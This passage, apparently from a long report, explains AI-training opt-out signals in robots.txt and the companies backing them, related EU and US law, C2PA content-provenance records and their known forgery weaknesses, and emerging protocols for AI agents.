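A company that supports the token can mostly reuse its old code, looking up the token instead of its crawler's name. It has to change one rule. Under the standard, a crawler that finds no group with its own name follows the group marked with an asterisk, but Kelley rules this out for the token. A site owner who has written "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /" has barred every crawler but has expressed no preference about training. Kelley noted that no robots.txt file published before his draft expresses such a preference.

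This is defensible, because some owners bar all crawlers to save bandwidth and have no view on AI. But an owner who barred everything because of AI now has to find out about the token and add it, while the companies change nothing. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that the draft in effect permits training until someone opts out. Kelley treats silence as no preference, like "unknown" in the AIPREF vocabulary, but a developer who wants the content will treat it as permission.

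Typing errors matter a little less than with "train-ai=n", because crawlers ignore capitalization when they match names. But a missing hyphen still has the same effect as stating no preference, since software will treat "__usage_aitraining" as the name of an unrecognized crawler.

The four companies made different promises:

| Company | Promise | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Honour the token, with a separate setting for live answers | 1 February 2027 |
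| Google | Honour the token, and read it as a refusal of live answers in Gemini as well | Early 2027 |
| OpenAI | Honour the token and keep its existing crawler controls | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Honour the token; work has begun | No date |

The dates come from Rijo (2026), *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. By early November, no company had said it was already following the token.

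The token uses the AIPREF definition of AI training, so it doesn't cover search or the pages a chatbot reads to answer a question. Cooper finds the lack of a search token notable, because Google and Microsoft, which dominate web search, could have made "search: yes; AI training: no" simple to declare. Kelley's format would allow that combination, since each purpose gets its own token. Google said only that discussions on the rest of the vocabulary were continuing.

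The companies also use slightly different words to describe what they will honour. In OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, the signal concerns "foundational generative AI training". The working group dropped its reference to foundation models months ago, so its definition now covers even a small generative model built for a single purpose. OpenAI may have been writing loosely, but a site owner cannot tell from the announcement whether the signal covers such a model.

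### Where the same line has different effects

Google already had its own token, Google-Extended, which covers both training future Gemini models and grounding answers in the Gemini app and on Google's cloud platform. John Mueller of Google wrote that if a site refuses training through the shared token and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat Google-Extended as refused too (quoted in Schwartz 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). A newspaper that refuses training this way but wants to remain in Gemini's answers would therefore disappear from them.

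The newspaper can add a group that allows Google-Extended, and Google treats that group as the more specific instruction. But Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, and Sasson found nothing in Google's crawler documentation that would let a site refuse training and keep grounding. If the newspaper allows Google-Extended in order to get back into the answers, it appears to permit training as well.

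According to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, Microsoft lets site owners refuse training and grounding separately, or allow grounding only in Microsoft's own products and not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Neither refusal affects a page's ranking in ordinary Bing results, though refusing grounding makes the page less visible in AI answers.

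The move also changes the default for some sites. Since 2023, owners have been able to use the NoArchive and NoCache tags to limit Microsoft's AI use of a page. From 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop reading those tags for this purpose and will treat a page without a new preference as allowing grounding. Owners who still use the old tags can record a temporary preference from 15 December, but it expires at the end of September 2027. Owners who rely on the old tags and don't hear about the change will lose the limits they had set.

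Sasson points out that once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags across the whole site. A magazine that has tagged 5,000 articles would lose protection on all of them if it tried the new setting on its home page alone.

### A standard that may not need the IETF

Cooper argues that the token could become a de facto standard whatever the working group decides. The group adopted the two drafts on vocabulary and attachment after reaching rough consensus to pursue them, but it has not adopted Kelley's, which is one of more than 1,000 drafts that individuals submit each year. But site owners care about which line the big crawlers read. If enough sites add the token because four large companies follow it, its formal status will hardly matter.

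Springer called the joint announcement "the antithesis" of the standards process, because the companies backed a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. The companies have a partial defense, since robots.txt was a de facto standard for decades before it became an RFC, and experience with running code often improves a specification. But when robots.txt appeared in 1994, nobody was negotiating an alternative. The publishers in AIPREF want a term for live answers, and the companies have now given site owners the part that the companies minded least.

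The definition is also still unsettled, and the editors changed it as recently as September. A site owner who adds the token this winter refuses "AI training" under whatever wording the group eventually settles on, so the refusal may widen or narrow without any edit to the file. The more sites use the token, the harder it will be for the group to change the meaning much.

The antitrust ruling that Nottingham sent to the list does not mention the token, but it keeps participants from arguing at length that four competitors harmed competition by announcing the same mechanism on the same day. Kelley's draft remains an individual submission and expires on 3 May 2027 unless someone renews it.

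A company may promise an opt-out tool and then not deliver it. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would identify copyrighted text, images, audio and video and apply their creators' preferences. VentureBeat's *OpenAI will release a Media Manager tool in 2025* described it as a way to exempt particular works, which robots.txt cannot do for people who do not control the sites where their work appears. OpenAI had not released it by January 2025. *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority."

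The new promise is easier to keep, since it mostly requires a change to software that already reads robots.txt. As with Do Not Track, making the promise exposes a company to legal risk in the United States. Meta has not made the promise. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express preferences, which does not commit it to obeying them.

Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, called the token "window dressing". The four companies have not ruled out buying pages from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, so a page could reach a model through a supplier that never read the token. A company could close this gap by checking the current robots.txt file of every site in a data set it buys. Bannister still thought the token was worth adding as one control among many.

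### When copyright law makes a refusal binding

In the EU, a refusal can legally bind a company that has not promised to honour it. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or data, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For online content, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example of how to reserve it. A company that trains on a reserved work needs a licence or another exception. Article 3 gives research organisations and cultural heritage institutions a separate exception that rights holders cannot opt out of.

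The directive does not list which formats count as a valid opt-out, so courts have had to decide. In October 2024, an Amsterdam court ruled that news publishers had not validly reserved their rights against a media monitoring firm. Their robots.txt files barred only a few named AI crawlers, not the firm's. The shared token avoids this problem because it applies to a use rather than to named crawlers.

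The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website in 2021 while building a data set for AI training. The site's terms of use barred automated programs, but in ordinary English. The Hamburg regional court dismissed his claim in 2024 under the research exception, and suggested in passing that plain language might be machine-readable now that AI can understand it. The appeal court, which also ruled for LAION in December 2025, held that a reservation in plain language had not been machine-readable by the technology of 2021. Whether a reservation counts as machine-readable therefore depends partly on what software could read at the time. A company that has announced support for "__usage_ai-training" would find it very hard to argue that it could not read that signal.

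The AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. The code of practice sets out how a company can show that it does so. Its signatories promise to follow robots.txt in its RFC form and in later IETF versions that are practical to implement. They also promise to respect other machine-readable formats that a standards organisation has adopted, or that rights holders use widely after discussions at EU level. A de facto standard can therefore gain legal significance without becoming an RFC, which makes Cooper's prediction more important. Google has already described the token as consistent with the code. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act's duty still applies to it.

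American copyright law has no comparable opt-out. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt files and so broken the law against getting around digital locks. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to the lawn. The judge did not decide whether the copying itself was lawful. The EFF argued in 2023 that scraping public pages for AI training was lawful, but thought it useful for website owners to have an automatic way to object. OpenAI published a post titled *Fair use benefits everyone* on the day it promised to honour the token, so it presumably believes American law does not require it to do so.

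### Separate controls by order of a regulator

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has obtained from Google a way for sites to opt out of AI features in search, something AIPREF has discussed for two years. In October 2025 the CMA found that Google had strategic market status in search, which lets the CMA impose rules on how the company behaves. It opened a consultation on those rules in January 2026. Google said the same day that it was "exploring" an opt-out, and by March it was "developing" one, according to Search Engine Journal. In June the CMA imposed a binding requirement, and Google began testing the opt-out.

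Before then, a publisher had no simple way to stay in Google's search results and out of AI Overviews, the summaries above them. Google-Extended did not cover those summaries. The new switch in Google's Search Console removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google's Discover feed. EMARKETER's *Google’s UK-forced AI toggle gives publishers an opt-out without penalty* reports that using the switch does not lower a site's ranking in ordinary results. Sites stay included unless the owner changes the setting, as PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* notes. Google was still rolling out the switch to a subset of owners when it published the instructions.

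Publishers will find it hard to judge whether to use the switch, partly because they lack data. The site thekeyword.co cites one measurement in which an AI Overview cut desktop clicks by 47.5 percent. Opting out may not bring those clicks back, because a summary drawn from other sites may still appear above the publisher's link. Google's reports show how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked. The CMA's notes on the requirement say that Google should also provide clicks and click-through rates, separately from those for ordinary search.

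The CMA could act because it did not need Google's agreement and had to deal with only one company, but this also makes the result narrow. The switch is a setting in a Google account, so other companies' crawlers cannot read it, and a photographer whose pictures appear on someone else's site cannot use it. A standard format would let the publisher state the choice once for every search engine, but the group drafting one cannot require anyone to follow it.

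### Blocking, licences and payment

Publishers have also turned to private systems. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, add a line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" to robots.txt. A third term, "ai-input", covers pages that an AI system reads to produce an answer. Cloudflare put the line into the files it manages for about 3.8 million domains, refusing training and stating no preference on "ai-input". It also added text declaring that any restriction counts as a reservation of rights under the EU directive.

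Cloudflare adds a refusal for millions of owners who would never have written one, but this raises the same question as Microsoft's Do Not Track default did in 2012, which is whether a company's default counts as the user's own choice. The directive requires the rights holder to make the reservation expressly, and an AI company could argue that Cloudflare made this one. It would be reasonable to answer that the owners chose to have Cloudflare manage their files, if they knew what it would add. *AIPREF Content-Usage*, a guide from the website auditing company Lumar, notes that Content Signals are not on a path to becoming an internet standard.

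Really Simple Licensing (RSL), launched the same month, is for publishers who would allow training if they were paid. A line in robots.txt points to a file of licence terms, which might require attribution, a subscription, or a fee for each crawl or each time a model uses the content in an answer. The format lets a company find the price without contacting the publisher. An operator who ignores robots.txt will ignore the price too, so RSL depends on publishers being able to withhold their content from operators who don't accept the terms.

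Websites can enforce their preferences by blocking crawlers at the network level. Cloudflare's servers sit between a website and its visitors, so they can refuse a crawler's request. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, and it has offered some publishers a system for charging crawlers for access. Blocking works even on companies that have not agreed to respect a site's preferences, provided that Cloudflare recognises the crawler. It does little about copies already in Common Crawl, and it can also shut out archives and researchers, as EFF fears.

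Payment is most likely where an AI company needs fresh pages. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of the Internet Licensing Collective, which offers publishers a way to earn money from content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). Microsoft has a paid programme for publishers whose work appears in Copilot's answers. One licensee is a small start, and Yahoo is a far smaller buyer than Google.

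| Method | Who gains most | What it does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training token | Owners who cannot keep up with new crawler names, and the four companies, which face a refusal they can live with | Live answers, and companies that have not joined |
| Content Signals | Cloudflare's customers, who get a refusal without writing it | Operators who do not read the line |
| RSL | Publishers with archives that are worth a fee | Operators who take pages without a licence |
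| Network blocking | Sites whose pages AI companies need now, and Cloudflare as gatekeeper | Disguised crawlers and copies held elsewhere |
| Collective licensing | Publishers too small to negotiate alone | AI companies that see no need to buy |

AI companies can use contracts too. In October 2026 Meta was preparing commercial terms that, according to Technical SEO News, would give it the right to crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products. Publishers objected together, and Meta delayed the change by a month (Guaglione, 2026, *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback*). Under terms like these, a newspaper could refuse training in robots.txt and permit it by advertising on Facebook. The permission would probably take precedence because it is part of a contract.

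## Recording where content came from

A photographer who writes "train-ai=n" into a picture file is asking that the picture not be used to train AI. The same file can also hold a provenance record, which is signed data stating how someone made the picture and what happened to it afterwards. Whether those events took place is a question of fact, but the drafters of a provenance standard still have to choose which events to record, whether to name the people involved and whose signature a reader should believe. People disagree about these choices, and more facts would not settle the disagreement.

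The leading specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic set up in February 2021. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026, according to C2PA announcements. Its records are publicly called Content Credentials. The current version of the specification, 2.4, covers common formats for images, video, audio and documents, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

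### How software builds and checks a record

When a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the specification, the camera writes a record containing assertions, which are statements about the picture such as the camera's model, the time and the location. One assertion holds a hash, a short code that software computes from the contents of the file. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so anyone can recompute it later to check whether the record still belongs to the picture. C2PA calls this a hard binding, and each standard record must contain exactly one.

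The camera then lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. If somebody changes the time in an assertion, the check fails. In C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest. The manifest is usually stored in the picture file, though software can also store it separately.

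An editing program that opens the picture leaves the old manifest unchanged and adds a new one, with its own hash and signature. The new manifest lists the earlier picture as an "ingredient", so the manifests form a chain back to the camera. Only the newest manifest's hash can match the current file. C2PA (2026) allows later software to redact an earlier assertion, such as a location, but not to rewrite it, and the new claim must declare the redaction.

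The software that checks a record, called a validator, also checks the signer. The signing key comes with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's holder. C2PA publishes a Trust List of the authorities it accepts. If the record is intact, the validator reports it as "trusted" when the list covers the signer and "valid" when it doesn't.

None of these checks tests whether the assertions are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a valid signature certifies only that nobody has changed the data since a particular key signed it. A company can sign a false provenance record, just as it could publish a false P3P policy.

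### One photo from the camera to a social network

A newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street, and the picture desk crops it. A designer then needs a wider version for the top of a web page and has an AI tool extend the sky. Leaving out most of the detail, the file now contains this:

```
RECORD 1    signed with the camera's key
  action    c2pa.created
  source    digitalCapture
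  hash      fits the original photo

RECORD 2    signed with the photo editor's key
  action    c2pa.opened (record 1), c2pa.cropped
  hash      fits the cropped photo

RECORD 3    signed with the photo editor's key
  action    c2pa.opened (record 2), c2pa.edited
  source    compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia
  hash      fits the photo with the longer sky
```

The long word in record 3 is a code for a picture that someone has altered with generative AI. The names of the photographer, the designer and the newspaper do not appear anywhere.

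| Stage | What the file holds | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Taken | Record 1 | A validator shows the camera, the time and that the picture came from a sensor |
| Cropped | Records 1 and 2 | The validator adds that someone cropped it, and may show a preview of the uncropped version |
| Sky extended | Records 1 to 3 | The validator adds that AI altered it, and where, if the tool marked the area |
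| Posted, and the platform uses the record | Records 1 to 3, and perhaps one from the platform | Whatever label the platform has chosen |
| Posted, and the platform removes the record | Nothing | Nothing |

The last two rows leave out a third possibility. Most platforms shrink or recompress uploaded pictures, which changes the hash. If a platform then copies the old records across without adding its own, a validator will report a mismatch even though nobody tried to deceive anyone.

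C2PA has two ways of recovering a lost record. A watermark hides a small amount of data in the picture, and a fingerprint is a number computed from the picture's appearance that software can look up in a database. Either can survive a screenshot. C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are only probable, so a recovered record is weaker evidence than one whose hash matches the picture.

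### Whether the record names anyone

A newspaper usually wants its name on its pictures so that readers can hold it responsible for them. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner wants viewers to believe the film without learning who shot it. Requiring every record of origin to name the maker would serve the newspaper but endanger the person filming.

C2PA first leaned towards naming people. Version 1.3 of its specification, from April 2023, described records as disclosing who created or changed a file. Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed the field for the people involved in an edit, and the signers became cameras and programs. The core specification therefore does not require anyone to be named. The method for naming a person or an organisation is now set out in *Identity Assertion*, a separate specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) that people can use alongside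 C2PA's.

Leaving out the name does not make a witness anonymous, because the record can still contain the time, the place and the type of camera. It may also contain a preview of an earlier version, so a witness who crops a friend out of the picture may still publish the friend's face in the preview. The witness needs an app that lets them leave these things out. An earlier C2PA text stated that creators and publishers "always have control" over which data goes in, but the January 2026 version only strongly encourages software makers to offer that control.

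Protecting privacy has also made the records easier to forge. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the security of versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. It lets software exclude parts of a file from the hash, partly so that a photographer can remove a location later without invalidating the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored the location in an excluded part. The researchers changed the location, and an approved validator displayed the false one without a warning. A forger could use this to make a real photograph of a bombed street appear to come from another city.

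The same conflict arises when a maker revokes (cancels) a certificate because someone has misused its key. To check whether a certificate has been revoked, a validator may have to ask the certificate authority, which could then learn that someone is viewing a file signed with it. C2PA made this check optional to protect viewers. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that validators could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and check it privately, but the specification forbids such lists. If they are right, the drafters could have protected viewers' privacy without giving up security.

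### Who decides which signers to trust

Version 2.0 also introduced the C2PA Trust List as a default. To be covered, a company's product must pass C2PA's Conformance Program, which opened on 4 June 2025, and the company must then obtain a certificate from a listed authority. C2PA says the cost varies with the authority and the level of security. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and C2PA warned buyers of a queue.

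A volunteer who writes a free photo editor can therefore produce a record with no errors that validators report as "valid" but not "trusted". C2PA's guiding principles bar the specification from judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad". The Trust List is consistent with this only in a narrow sense, because it judges signers and not their statements, a distinction that makes little difference to someone looking at the volunteer's picture.

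The specification lets validators use other lists as well, so it does not settle which signers they trust. In IPTC's *Origin Verified News Publishers List*, the news industry's own body vouches for publishers such as Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. C2PA's list covers the tool that made the record, not the organisation behind the picture, so a newsroom will want both. But most people will only see the result from whichever list their phone or social network has built in, and the companies on C2PA's steering committee make many of those products.

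The value of the list also depends on how strictly C2PA tests products. When the programme started, applicants declared their own compliance, according to a presentation recorded in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). C2PA tells buyers that a listing is an independent signal of correctness, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification still relied largely on companies' own reports and did not examine source code or product behaviour. They also found two approved validators that disagreed about whether the same picture was valid.

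### Real signatures on fake pictures

In September 2025 a photographer who uses the name Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an image that AI had made. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon suspended its signing service and announced that it would cancel every certificate it had issued. Cameras that already had a certificate could still sign images after the suspension, unless their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Months after the cancellation, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still reported the fake as valid. Another approved validator rejected it, but neither told the user that the certificate had been cancelled.

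Phones have the same weakness. In August 2026 the security researcher Buchanan (2026) published, in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, an AI image that a validator accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app. The app holds the highest security rating that C2PA's programme currently defines. YouTube showed "captured with a camera" under a fake video Buchanan had signed, until Google apparently removed the notice. Buchanan didn't need to extract the secret key, because whoever controls the phone can make it sign. New software can fix some of these flaws, but Buchanan argues that hardware flaws in phones already sold will remain.

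A forger can also photograph a screen without tampering with the phone or camera. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* checks whether the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene or a flat image, but only for still pictures. The records still have some value, since forging one takes more effort than typing a caption. But a "captured with a camera" notice is least reliable where a forger has the most to gain, for example during a war or an election.

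Genuine records can also fail verification. According to C2PA, a camera's record stays valid indefinitely if a trusted service has timestamped it. But when Golaszewski and colleagues tested a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State, it passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months.

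### How much AI makes a picture "AI-generated"

The designer used AI only to extend the sky. Some readers will think that the flood photo is now an AI picture, others that it is still a photograph with a wider margin. For AI edits, the specification requires a code for the type of source, and takes the codes from a list that IPTC maintains:

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| trainedAlgorithmicMedia | A model made the whole thing |
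| compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia | Someone corrected, enhanced or added to existing material with generative AI |
| compositeSynthetic | A mixture of elements, at least one of them from generative AI |
| humanEdits | A person made the change |

The codes do not include a threshold, so removing a speck of dust with an AI tool produces the same second code as putting a gun into a man's hand. A percentage would not help, because a replaced sky might cover 40 percent of the picture and an added gun 1 percent. Readers care whether the change affects the picture's meaning. The specification has a term for that, "editorial transformation", but does not connect it to the codes. A tool can mark which region it altered, and a reader who sees that only the sky changed can judge the edit without a threshold.

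C2PA's own guidance shows how easily the codes can lead to mislabeling. One of its sample records describes opening an existing picture and enhancing it with an AI tool, and attaches "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" to the enhancement step. The same document defines that code to mean that a model made the entire picture. The sample might apply the code only to the new material, but a platform that searches files for the code would label the enhanced picture as AI-generated.

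The decision therefore falls to whoever designs the label. In 2024, for example, Meta put "Made with AI" on pictures that photographers had only retouched, then changed the wording to "AI info" that July. A drafter who wants platforms to treat small edits alike would have to write rules for display as well as recording, and C2PA has largely left display to the platforms.

The opposite case is just as unsettled. An illustrator might generate a rough picture with AI and then repaint nearly all of it by hand. The record of the repainting carries "humanEdits", but the earlier record still shows that a model made the starting image. A platform will therefore label the illustration as AI if it reads the whole chain of records, but not if it reads only the last one.

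### What a missing record means

C2PA's deployment guidance advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", though its specification does not cover what viewers should conclude when a file has no credentials. The advice groups two very different situations. Invalid credentials mean that something has changed since signing, whereas missing ones usually mean that the camera never wrote them or that a website removed them.

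A missing record is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more honest photographers use the system. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pictures are genuine, 100 are fake, and none of the fakes has a record. If 10 percent of the genuine pictures have records, 810 genuine pictures and 100 fakes have none, so a picture without a record has an 11 percent chance of being fake, barely more than the 10 percent for all pictures. If 90 percent of the genuine pictures have records, only 90 genuine pictures lack them, and the chance rises to 53 percent.

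Suspicion of pictures without records thus becomes more reasonable as the system spreads, which harms the people who took the remaining 90 pictures. They may own an old phone, use free software, or have removed the record because it was dangerous to keep. Making records optional cannot protect them from this suspicion. The wording of the notice can reduce the harm, and "no record available" is more accurate than "unverified", which sounds as if the picture failed a test.

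### Where the training preference went

Early versions of the C2PA specification had a field for the photographer's refusal of AI training, with separate entries for data mining, AI training, generative AI training and the use of content by a finished model. Version 2.0 dropped the field. On 1 March 2024, Le Meur (2024) asked a W3C mailing list on text and data mining how people were now supposed to refuse, and warned that the field's absence could make people think C2PA had no interest in opting out.

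Rosenthol of Adobe answered that the field had moved to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a new group concerned with identity, authorship and ownership, and that technically everything remained the same. But CAWG's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* changed the label prefix from "c2pa." to "cawg.", so a crawler that looks only for the old label will not find a refusal written under the new one.

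The move makes legal sense. Since version 2.0, a camera or program signs the record, and neither owns the copyright. EU law requires the refusal to come from the rights holder, so it belongs with a statement of who the rights holder is. But the new location is much less well known. In January 2026, C2PA (2026) corrected an EU consultation that referred to "C2PA TDM Assertions", where TDM stands for text and data mining. It replied that its specification has no such assertion and that the subject is out of scope, though others may add their own.

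A photographer can put a signed refusal in a picture, and it will travel with the file, unlike a line in robots.txt. However, the four entries in the field that holds the refusal do not match the AIPREF categories, and a platform that strips the provenance record also removes the refusal.

### Whether platforms keep and show the records

Late in 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, with the record of its origin attached. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and it put the notice where few people would look, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*.

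Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test that October. It published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tools.

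Indicator repeated the test in spring 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about 50 percent and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the earlier test. Whether an item was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Meta, a member of C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to be adding any records to pictures from meta.ai.

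These tests count labels, which only indirectly measure what happens to the records. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the records and use them internally without showing them to users. The tests also used only AI content, so a platform that labelled every post, including genuine photographs, would have scored 100 percent. An audit that also uploaded camera photographs and lightly edited ones would show whether the labels distinguish them from AI content. The tests were still an easy case, because the files came from large companies that had promised to mark them, while someone who wants to deceive can use a tool that adds no mark.

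### What the law has decided in Europe, California and China

David Evan Harris, who helped write California's labelling law, concluded from the second audit that voluntary commitments by the tech companies "cannot be taken seriously". By late 2026 three large jurisdictions had laws on the subject, and each settles some of the questions that C2PA left open:

| | EU, AI Act | California, AI Transparency Act | China, labelling measures |
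|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | AI tools must mark images, audio, video and text | Large AI tools must mark images, audio and video | AI tools must write a mark into the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Whoever publishes a deepfake must disclose it, as must publishers of some AI text on public matters | The tool must offer the user one | The tool must add one to most content that could mislead |
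| Social platforms | No separate duty in the labelling article | Must show available records and not knowingly strip them | Must look for marks and label posts |
| Start | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 for tools, January 2027 for platforms | 1 September 2025 |

The European Commission announced a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany the EU's rules in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (10 June 2026). One section covers companies that provide AI systems and another covers companies that use them. The law firm Jones Day, in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance. The Commission had also proposed extra time for AI tools already on the market, so the rules may start later for older products. In August, Adobe began automatically attaching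 C2PA records to AI-made and AI-edited content across its products, citing new regulations in *Generative AI content transparency*.

The AI Act exempts tools from its marking requirement if they assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. Brightening the flood photo would therefore not require a mark, while extending the sky might. The Act leaves regulators and courts to decide what "substantially" means, so it is still disputed which edits need a mark.

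California's law addresses the removal of records, the weak point in the platform tests. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, and tell users when it is available. The law doesn't name C2PA, but the requirement applies to formats of this kind. From 2028, camera makers must give users of new devices the option to record provenance data. The checking tool that AI companies must provide may report which system made a file, but must not report personal data about the user.

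Under China's measures, if a file has no mark and its uploader declares nothing, but the platform detects signs of AI, the platform must label the post as suspected AI content. A user may ask an AI service for a picture without the visible label and take over the duty to label it. The service must then log who received the picture and keep the log for at least six months. Anonymous satirists have far less protection under this rule than under California's.

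The laws are hardest to reconcile on visible labels. Consider a realistic AI picture of an invented village, used to decorate a menu. A service in China must label it visibly unless the user asks otherwise. In California the user chooses whether to add a visible label. In the EU the picture needs a hidden mark, but it needs a visible label only if it could pass for a real place. A company that sells one product everywhere must either set the default by country or apply the strictest rule everywhere. If every picture has a visible label, the labels give readers little help in identifying the ones meant to deceive them.

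The hidden marks can also interfere with each other. China's national standard has its own metadata field, so a C2PA record alone is not enough there, and platforms must add their own details to a file when they publish it. If the hash in the C2PA record covers that part of the file, it no longer matches once the details are added. Excluding the metadata from the hash avoids this, but creates the kind of gap that let researchers change the location on a Pixel photograph. Golaszewski and colleagues want the hash to cover every bit of the file. A platform that adds its details could then keep the record valid only by also adding its own signed record.

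## Writing rules for AI agents

Standards for AI agents cover software that acts on other people's computer systems on someone's behalf. If a person sends an agent to buy shoes from a shop whose terms forbid bots, the agent will exchange messages with the shop and a payment company, and perhaps with other agents. The designers of each message format decide which facts it can carry, and this affects who gets what they want.

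### Four kinds of protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects an AI model to tools, such as a shop's product search. Whoever offers the tools runs an MCP server, which lists each tool's name, plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The model picks a tool and sends a call, such as a search for running shoes in size 39, and the server returns the result.

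Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file with its name, address and skills. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, which the first agent can accept, reject or answer with a question. Neither has to reveal which model it runs on.

Web Bot Auth lets a website check which operator's software sent a request. The operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, much as a camera signs a photograph under the C2PA specification.

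Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies. The protocol uses a signed statement, called a "mandate", to record a person's permission for an AI agent to buy something. The person signs the mandate, and the shop and the payment company can check it later.

| Protocol | Who governs it | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Linux Foundation | De facto standard |
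| A2A | Linux Foundation | Published and open to anyone, outside the IETF and W3C |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working group | Drafts |
| AP2 | Google began it with payment companies | Industry specification, outside the IETF and W3C |

The Linux Foundation hosts open-source projects that its member companies pay for. According to the slides for a July 2026 session, IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)* (2026), these projects include both MCP and A2A, and the IETF cannot direct them. An IETF group could publish a better way to call a tool, but it could not make anyone change MCP.

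### What the IETF and W3C are adding

The IETF has spent 2026 deciding which parts of this subject to take on. In *AI Protocols*, Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) proposed in March that it work on sessions between agents, human involvement in decisions, and access tokens with narrow limits. In July, the IETF held a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session to test whether the subject was ready for a working group. Participants strongly supported forming one but did not support the scope as written (IETF, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*).

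A narrower group, DAWN, got its charter in October. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) limits it to how software finds an agent and learns what it offers. For now, the charter excludes ranking agents, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. It lists AGENTPROTO among the groups DAWN will coordinate with.

Most of the discussion of agents at the November meeting in San Francisco concerned identity and authority. The OAuth group, whose standard lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password, met jointly with WIMSE, which works on the identity of programs. OAuth is almost two decades old, and Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that its working group has been asking whether its assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement.

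Proposals are multiplying. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent designs called AAuth. Dick Hardt's now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards organisation. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. The WIMSE group is working on a third approach, called AIMS.

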